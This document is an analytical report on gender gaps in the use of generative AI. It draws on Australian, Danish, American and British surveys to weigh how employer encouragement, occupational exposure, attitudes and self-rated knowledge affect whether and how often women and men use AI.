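Seniority could explain some of the gap. Salesforce found that 67% of senior managers and directors used generative AI, compared with 39% of junior managers and team leaders and 34% of people who managed nobody. If half of the men but only a third of the women held senior jobs, that difference alone would put men about 5 points ahead. Seniority could explain the full 21 points only if the share of men in senior jobs were about 70 points higher than the share of women, which is not credible.

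A 21-point gap between full-time men and women in 2026 would be hard to reconcile with Roy Morgan's figures. Full-time workers are 51% of AI users but only about 40% of the population, so about 74% of full-time workers must use AI. If men were 21 points ahead, the rates would be 82% for men and 61% for women. For the overall split to stay even, AI use among people without full-time jobs would have to be 55% for women and 37% for men. Women in that group are more likely to work part time, which may raise their use a little, but an 18-point lead seems too large. If full-time men and women use AI equally, the rates for people without full-time jobs are 49% for women and 45% for men, which is much more plausible.

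Roy Morgan's figures on the gender split don't rule out a gap in use at work, because they count use anywhere. A woman who uses ChatGPT only at home and a man who uses it only at the office both count as users.

Newer Australian surveys show how common AI has become at work but include little about gender. Salesforce's *AI is Widespread in Australian Workplaces But Fragmentation is Holding Back Impact* reports that 66% of workers regularly used at least one AI tool at work in May 2026. The analytics firm Amplitude found that 27% of office workers used AI daily, according to Shepparton News.

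AI use at work was even higher in a survey by the Australian Services Union, which represents a largely female workforce. *Women at more risk of AI disruption at work* (Page, 2026) reports that it rose from 73% in 2025 to 78.5% in 2026, although only 32.5% of workplaces offered training. Many women clearly use AI at work, but the men in those workplaces may use it more.

### Men and women in the same occupation

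The best evidence on men and women who do similar work is Danish. *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, a July 2024 working paper by Humlum and Vestergaard, reported that women were 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to say they had used ChatGPT. The OECD policy brief *Algorithm and Eve* cites this result.

The published version gives a smaller gap of 16 points. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) draws on answers from 18,000 workers, collected between November 2023 and January 2024. They worked in 11 occupations where ChatGPT could save time, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. The figures may differ because the 16-point gap is in use for work, while the working paper's summary refers to having used ChatGPT at all.

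Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records, so they could compare increasingly similar people. The gender gap was:

- 16 points between men and women in the same occupation
- 14 points after also accounting for age, experience, earnings and wealth
- 12 points after also accounting for workplace and the mix of tasks

About three quarters of the gap therefore remained between colleagues doing much the same work.

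Differences between jobs matter more in surveys that cover a wider range of work. Human Resources Online's *AI adoption higher among men than women* describes a survey of 5,549 people in 17 countries who had trained with the organisation Generation. The survey found that 81.3% of men and 58.8% of women used AI at work, and that the gap was largely because more of the women were in skilled trades, where few people use AI. In technology jobs, men and women used it almost equally.

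The Danish women and men had similar expectations of what ChatGPT could do. On average, women thought it could halve the time needed for 37% of their occupation's tasks, and men thought 38%. But women were less certain of their estimates and more likely to say they needed training. Among workers who expected large time savings on a task but didn't plan to use ChatGPT for it, 45% of women cited a need for training. Men more often cited employers' restrictions and confidential data.

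Humlum and Vestergaard also told randomly selected workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. This changed the workers' beliefs but not how much they used ChatGPT over the next two weeks. Women responded more strongly to the information than men, so persistent doubts about the technology are unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Only 7% of the Danish workers had an active paid ChatGPT subscription. Roy Morgan doesn't report how many Australian men and women pay for AI. Counting personal subscriptions would also miss some use at work, because employers pay for some accounts. Employer-paid accounts may be especially common for Copilot and Claude, since more than 60% of their users work full time.

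A year later, in late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in the same occupations for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and found that the gap had narrowed. The proportion who had used ChatGPT for work had risen from 40% to 49%, and women were 12.3 percentage points less likely than men to have done so, down from 15.9.

### Encouragement, training and credit

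Many Danish employers introduced chatbot policies and training between the two surveys, which Humlum and Vestergaard think may explain much of the change. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers had used one for work, compared with 47% where they did not. The gender gap was 12 points without encouragement, 5 points with it, and 3.6 points in workplaces that provided training.

Part of this narrowing is unavoidable when nearly everyone uses chatbots, because few non-users of either sex are left. Odds are less affected by this. Assuming the overall rates are midway between men's and women's, women's odds of using chatbots were 38% lower than men's without encouragement and 30% lower with it. The gap still narrowed, but by much less than the fall from 12 points to 5 suggests.

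Encouragement alone may widen the gender gap in frequent use, whereas training was associated with a smaller gap at every frequency, including daily. An employer that only encourages AI use could therefore bring the numbers of male and female users closer together while widening the gap in daily use. A count of people who used AI in a four-week period would show the numbers of users converging but miss the wider gap in daily use.

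Employer bans reduced chatbot use to about a third of the usual rate, but about 80% of the gender gap remained. This implies that men were nearly twice as likely as women to use chatbots despite a ban, a pattern similar to that among the Norwegian students who said they would ignore one.

Employers chose these policies, so workplaces that encouraged AI may have had more workers who already liked it. However, the gaps in use between workplaces remained after Humlum and Vestergaard accounted for the firm's age, size and productivity, and for the tasks people did.

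American men may get more encouragement to use AI at work than women do. In Lean In's survey, 37% of men and 30% of women said their managers encouraged them to use it. Among people who had used AI at work, 23% of men and 18% of women had been praised for it. Lean In describes women as 23% less likely than men to get their managers' support, but the correct figure is 19%; 23% is how much more likely men are to get it. With about 600 workers in the sample, neither gap would exceed its margin of error.

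Even if the difference in encouragement is real, it would explain only part of the gap in use. Danish workers whose employers encouraged chatbots were 36 points more likely to have used one for work and 13 points more likely to use one daily. If encouragement has the same effect in the United States, a 7-point difference would put men 2.5 points ahead in ever having used AI at work and 1 point ahead in daily use. Lean In found gaps of 5 and 6 points, respectively. Managers may also praise men more because men use AI more often, rather than the other way round.

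Women could also have a reason to avoid AI if colleagues think less of them for using it. In *When AI Met Gender*, a review for King's College London, Seo and Chung conclude that others judge women who use AI to be less competent.

A convincing test would ask people to rate identical work while changing only the worker's sex and whether the worker used AI. Using AI would have to lower women's ratings more than men's. Finding that women who use AI get lower ratings than men who use it would not be enough, because reviewers might rate women lower anyway.

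Lean In found that 29% of women and 22% of men worried that others would see their use of AI as cheating. This fits Seo and Chung's conclusion, although people can worry about a penalty that doesn't exist.

### Jobs exposed to AI

If Australian women use AI less at work, it is probably not because their jobs are less suited to it. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations report *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), which Women's Agenda summarised, uses scores that estimate how much of each occupation's work generative AI could automate. This table shows all five of the report's groups.

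| Exposure to AI | Men's share of workers | Some of the largest occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 69.5% | Aged and disabled carers, electricians, truck drivers |
| Second least | 52.5% | Kitchenhands, waiters, motor mechanics |
| Middle | 47.6% | Registered nurses, storepersons, secondary school teachers |
| Second most | 49.5% | Sales assistants, office managers, ICT managers |
| Most | 43.7% | General clerks, retail managers, software programmers |
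| All workers | 51.9% | |

Based on these shares, working women are about 1.4 times as likely as working men to have one of the most exposed jobs and about half as likely to have one of the least exposed.

But men and women in jobs exposed to AI do not necessarily use it equally. In European workplaces, *From Exposure to Adoption* found almost no gender gap in the least exposed occupations. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupations. A lack of education or experience doesn't explain women's lower use, because accounting for both made the overall gap larger.

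Together, these patterns could produce an even split across a whole country. In a hypothetical country, 40 out of 100 men and 60 out of 100 women work in offices, where 70% of the men and 60% of the women use AI. If 30% of everyone else uses it, there are 46 male users and 48 female users. Women are slightly ahead overall, even though men are 10 percentage points ahead in offices. There could be a similar workplace gap within Roy Morgan's total.

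Exposure scores are estimates of what AI could do, not of what employers have done with it, so a high score doesn't mean that a job will disappear. DEWR explains that a new technology can replace workers in some tasks, but it can also create new tasks for people and raise productivity, which increases demand for the remaining work. The overall effect on employment could be positive or negative.

Employment in the Australian jobs most exposed to AI grew by 5.6% between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed jobs. Routine clerical work was already declining before ChatGPT. DEWR's statistical model implies that employment in a job one standard deviation above average in exposure was about 2% lower than its earlier trend would predict. The result was not statistically significant when DEWR used two other measures of exposure or left out the COVID-19 period.

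Unlike DEWR, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured which employers had adopted AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they found that employment of early-career workers had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark, but that workplaces adopting chatbots were not driving the decline. Using chatbots also had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours by December 2024, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

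Using chatbots less had therefore probably not cost women much pay. That could change, because chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'.

Earlier Australian evidence is also fairly reassuring. *The impact of AI exposure on labour market outcomes and well-being* (2025) used data from 2002 to 2022 and found that exposure to AI appeared to increase women's employment and wages. But almost all of that period was before ChatGPT, so the result may not hold for the tools people use now.

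Women's Agenda objects that DEWR's data end in February 2026, before many employers began using AI agents that can complete whole processes, such as matching invoices. More recent figures may be less reassuring. In November, Information Age's *AI is reducing job vacancies in these Australian industries* (2026) reported that new official data showed some industries faring worse than others.

The 5.6% growth figure could also combine different rates for men and women. Employment of software programmers, only 17% of whom are women, grew by 25% over the period. The same group includes general clerks (84% women) and receptionists (95% women). If programming accounted for much of the group's growth, employment in its mostly female occupations grew by less than 5.6%, and may have fallen. DEWR did not publish separate growth figures for men and women.

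## Why are Australian women warier of AI if they use it as much as men?

Australian women are less positive about AI than men, less likely to say they understand it and less interested in new technology, but about as many women as men use AI. This is less surprising than it seems, because the difference in attitudes would put men only about 5 percentage points ahead in use. Limited knowledge is not much of a barrier to use, since more than a third of people who have used generative AI claim no more than a basic understanding of it. Wariness may limit how often women use AI more than whether they use it at all, but most of the evidence for this comes from other countries.

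### What men and women think of AI

Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message poll of 3,543 adults in October 2025. Minderoo Foundation's *AI* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 2,004 adults. The January 2026 survey for Safe AI Campaign, which wants enforceable rules for AI, repeated several questions from the August survey. This table combines their results with those of the ANU survey.

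| Answer | Source | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI creates more problems than it solves | Roy Morgan | 61% | 69% |
| The same, "for you personally" | Roy Morgan | 55% | 66% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | Safe AI Campaign | 43% | 49% |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | Safe AI Campaign | 40% | 27% |
| AI's answers are mostly or highly reliable | Safe AI Campaign | 66% | 54% |
| AI is moving too fast | Safe AI Campaign | 59% | 66% |
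| AI is positive for me personally | Minderoo Foundation | 58% | 41% |
| Interested in emerging technology | Herrington and colleagues | 61.5% | 44.2% |
| At least a moderate understanding of generative AI | Herrington and colleagues | 34.3% | 27.8% |
| Fear of losing critical-thinking skills limits my use | Herrington and colleagues | 51.4% | 56.1% |

Roy Morgan's published answers do not include an undecided category. The January survey did include one, and 24% of women and 17% of men were unsure whether the risks or the benefits were greater. Women were 13 percentage points less likely than men to think the benefits were greater, but only 6 points more likely to think the risks were. So the difference is more a lack of enthusiasm than opposition. The August survey found almost the same percentages, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

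Both sexes have become more sceptical. Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023) put the overall share of sceptics at 57% in August 2023, compared with 65% in 2025. The 2023 figure was 62% for women and, according to ACS, the professional body for computing, 52% for men. The gap between them narrowed from 10 points to 8, but the 2023 poll had only 1,481 respondents, so a change that small could easily be due to chance.

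Women's doubts don't seem to come from a fear of catastrophe. In the October 2025 poll, 24% of women and 26% of men thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within two decades.

The gap in scepticism between women and men is, if anything, wider when people think about their own lives. When Roy Morgan asked about AI "for you personally", men's scepticism fell by 6 points and women's fell by only 3. This counts against the explanation that women find AI useful themselves but worry about what it does to society.

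North American research suggests that uncertainty is part of the reason. NDTV describes a November 2023 survey that asked nearly 3,000 people in the United States and Canada whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. On a ten-point scale, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. The researchers linked the difference to women's greater risk aversion, measured with lottery-style questions, and their greater exposure to disruption from AI. According to Northeastern University (2026), women were more sceptical of AI at work only when its economic effects were uncertain. Something similar could apply in Australia, where women are more likely than men to have the jobs most exposed to AI.

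### Does interest in technology explain the difference?

Herrington and colleagues found that women viewed generative AI less positively than men did, but that women and men who were equally interested in technology had similar views of it.

To see how this works, suppose that 50% of people who are interested in new technology view generative AI positively, along with 20% of everyone else, and that sex makes no difference within either group. The overall percentages are then:

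- men: 61.5% × 50% + 38.5% × 20% = 38.5%
- women: 44.2% × 50% + 55.8% × 20% = 33.3%

Men come out 5 points more positive only because more of them are interested. (The 50% and 20% are hypothetical, but they reproduce the 35.8% of all adults who viewed generative AI positively.)

Interest in emerging technology explains less of women's wariness than it appears to. The survey question gave generative AI as its first example of an emerging technology, so people who disliked AI had a reason to say they weren't interested. Accounting for interest may therefore remove some of the attitude it is supposed to explain. It also doesn't explain why fewer women are interested.

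Women were also stricter about other people's use of AI. When asked to imagine a document that a named professional had written partly with AI, women were less likely than men to find this acceptable and more likely to want a label on the document and government regulation.

The writer was randomly given a male or female name, which made no difference to any of the answers, including those on whether the writer was doing their job properly. This is some evidence against the idea that Australians judge women more harshly than men for using AI, although the survey had no question about the writer's competence.

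### Knowledge and confidence

Women also say they know less about AI. In the August 2025 survey, 51% of men and 37% of women said they knew a lot or a fair amount. Safe AI Campaign gives the January figures as 49% of men, 30% of women and 43% overall. The 30% is probably a misprint, because the overall figure would require about 37% of women, so the gap probably changed very little.

Good Things Australia's *Are women getting left behind?* (2026) draws on another survey, of 2,012 adults in August 2025. A third of women struggled to tell AI-generated content from real content, rising to 39% of mothers and 49% of grandmothers. Women were also less likely than men to turn to AI for help when something went wrong. The release describes the men's rates as different but doesn't give them. Feeling overwhelmed by technology and unsure where to begin was reported by 12% of women and 10% of men, a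 difference within the margin of error. The charity runs digital skills programs, including one for women, and promotes them in the release, so it has an interest in drawing attention to these gaps.

The largest difference in confidence is among young people. In the Gen Z study of 560 people aged 14 to 27, 41% of men but only 20% of women felt confident using AI, according to Dudley-Nicholson. The study found that men and women used AI equally, which suggests that confidence doesn't determine whether people try it.

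### How knowledge explained an American gap

In the United States in early 2024, lower knowledge did go with lower use. *The gen AI gender gap* (Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues, 2024), the Bank for International Settlements paper, draws on answers from 890 heads of household. They rated their own knowledge of generative AI from 1 to 7, and men averaged 3.4 and women 2.7.

The researchers then estimated how far women would be behind men who were similar in other ways:

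| What the comparison accounts for | Remaining gap in use |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 points |
| Income, education, age, work and other demographics | 10.4 points |
| Demographics, privacy and trust | 7.5 points |
| Demographics, expected benefits and risks | 8.4 points |
| Demographics and self-rated knowledge | 0.5 points |

These results overlap, because people who know more about AI may also trust it more. To divide up the gap, the researchers used a method that considers all the factors together, so their order in the calculation doesn't matter. For each factor, the method multiplies the difference between men and women by how strongly that factor is linked to use among otherwise similar people. For example, if men score 0.7 points higher on knowledge, and each extra point goes with a usage rate 11 percentage points higher, knowledge accounts for 7.7 percentage points of the gap.

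On this method, knowledge accounted for about 74% of the part of the gap these factors explained. Privacy and trust accounted for about half of the rest, and expected benefits and risks for the other half. Bloomberg's *Why Are Women Less Likely to Use AI?* (2024) put knowledge's share at almost two-thirds, but the paper gives three-quarters.

Aldasoro and colleagues caution that knowledge and use tend to rise together, so the link is not necessarily causal. Someone who starts using ChatGPT will soon feel more knowledgeable about AI. If people learned about AI only by using it, self-rated knowledge would be little more than a second measure of use, and controlling for knowledge would remove the gender gap whatever its cause.

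The American women were no more worried than the men about data breaches, which both rated at 5.71 out of 7. The two groups differed more in how much they trusted AI compared with humans, especially on medical matters. But in Australia, women were more likely than men to tell the ANU researchers that concerns about personal data limited their use of AI.

### How large a gap should wariness produce?

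The January survey's figures imply that about 86% of Australians who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks use it, compared with 43% of those who think the risks outweigh the benefits and 47% of those who are unsure. If these rates were the same for men and women, their differing opinions would result in 61% of men and 56% of women using AI.

That is a gap of 5 points, or about twice the one calculated from Roy Morgan's figures. Even this probably overstates the effect of wariness, because some people become more positive after trying AI and finding it useful.

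Men's greater knowledge of AI would also produce only a small gap in use. Suppose 80% of people with at least a moderate understanding of generative AI have used it, and 35% of everyone else has. Total use would then be about what the ANU survey found, and men's greater understanding would put them 3 points ahead of women, which is within that survey's margin of error.

Knowledge and attitudes may still keep some women from using AI, but only enough to lower women's rate of use by a few percentage points, which other influences could offset. Equal use is therefore not strong evidence that knowledge and attitudes have stopped mattering.

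### Have the tools become easier to use?

Using generative AI takes little expertise because it responds to ordinary sentences. In the ANU survey, 48.6% of adults had used it, but only 31.2% claimed at least a moderate understanding of it. Even if everyone in the second group had used it, at least 36% of users would have no more than a basic understanding by their own account.

If AI tools had become easier to use, that would explain a change since the American survey, but this is harder to show, since people could already type a question into ChatGPT in early 2024. Instead, more people may have become familiar with AI by seeing friends and colleagues use it and learning what it is good for. Repeating the American questions would show whether knowledge still predicts use as strongly, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

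### Do women understate what they know?

Self-ratings probably exaggerate the difference in knowledge. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that they measure what people believe about their skill rather than the skill itself.

*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) reports results from a test with right and wrong answers, on which 273 men averaged 29.7 and 235 women averaged 28.1. That gap is about a fifth of the typical spread in scores. By the same measure, the gap in the American self-ratings was about twice as large. The comparison is rough because the samples and the knowledge covered were different, but it suggests that women understate their knowledge, men overstate theirs, or both.

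A similar pattern appears on topics other than AI. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found in experiments that men were more confident than women in their answers to general questions, but not consistently more accurate.

This helps explain how women can report less knowledge of AI and still use it as much as men, but not why the United States had a large gap in use in 2024, when American women were presumably just as modest about what they knew. Something else must have changed since then, or must differ between the two countries.

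### Do work and study require it?

A small share of people may use AI only because their job requires it, whatever they think of it. In the January survey, 51% of adults used AI personally and 58% used it either personally or for work, so only about 7% used it solely for work. There is no obvious reason for this group to consist mainly of women, since men hold most full-time jobs and may also get more encouragement from managers to use it. Work could still matter indirectly if people who first try AI at the office then start using it at home.

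The evidence on AI use for study is more promising but limited to teenagers. In *Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement*, Renzella, Bergh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 199 students at two regional schools in New South Wales. They found that 65% of girls and 49.5% of boys used AI for schoolwork, and girls were also more likely to ask it for advice. But girls rated their understanding of how AI systems are trained lower than boys did, and they were less interested in AI careers.

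These girls used AI more than boys for a practical purpose but were less drawn to the technology itself, which is close to the pattern among Australian adults. However, the schoolwork result was only just statistically significant, and Renzella and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Using AI for homework also doesn't mean a school required it. Most Australian women are not students, so study can explain only a small part of their use.

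### Does wariness limit how much women use AI?

A wary person may try a free chatbot because doing so carries little risk, but hesitate to rely on it every day. That would fit the American surveys and Fifth Quadrant's Australian one, in which male users used AI more often than female users.

The best evidence linking wariness to how often people use AI is British. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* found that men led women in weekly personal use by 5.3 points overall, by 9.3 points among people concerned about AI's environmental impact, and by 16.8 points among people concerned about its effect on mental health. In the paper's statistical models of who used AI frequently, concern about AI's effects on society was the second most important predictor for women aged 18 to 35, but only the fifth for men of the same age.

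They then compared similar people from 2023 and 2024. Among young adults who were more optimistic about AI's effect on society than their earlier counterparts, women's use was 20 points higher (34% compared with 14%) and men's was 16 points higher (38% compared with 22%). Only the women's increase was statistically significant, which the researchers interpret as a sign that optimism narrows the gender gap. But the two increases are too close to show that optimism matters more for women. The study also didn't follow individuals over time, so it can't establish whether worry reduces use or use reduces worry.

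The British analysis also looked only at frequent use, so it can't show that wariness has more effect on how often people use AI than on whether they try it at all.

The ANU researchers asked whether people limited their use of AI because their critical-thinking skills would decline "with frequent use", and women were 4.7 points more likely than men to agree. Sex was the only characteristic with a statistically significant link to this answer.

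That difference alone is too small to matter much. If people with this worry were 30 points less likely to use AI every week, men would be only 1.4 points ahead in weekly use. Women also mentioned concerns about personal data and a lack of training more often, which could add to the effect, but the ANU report doesn't give percentages by gender for either.
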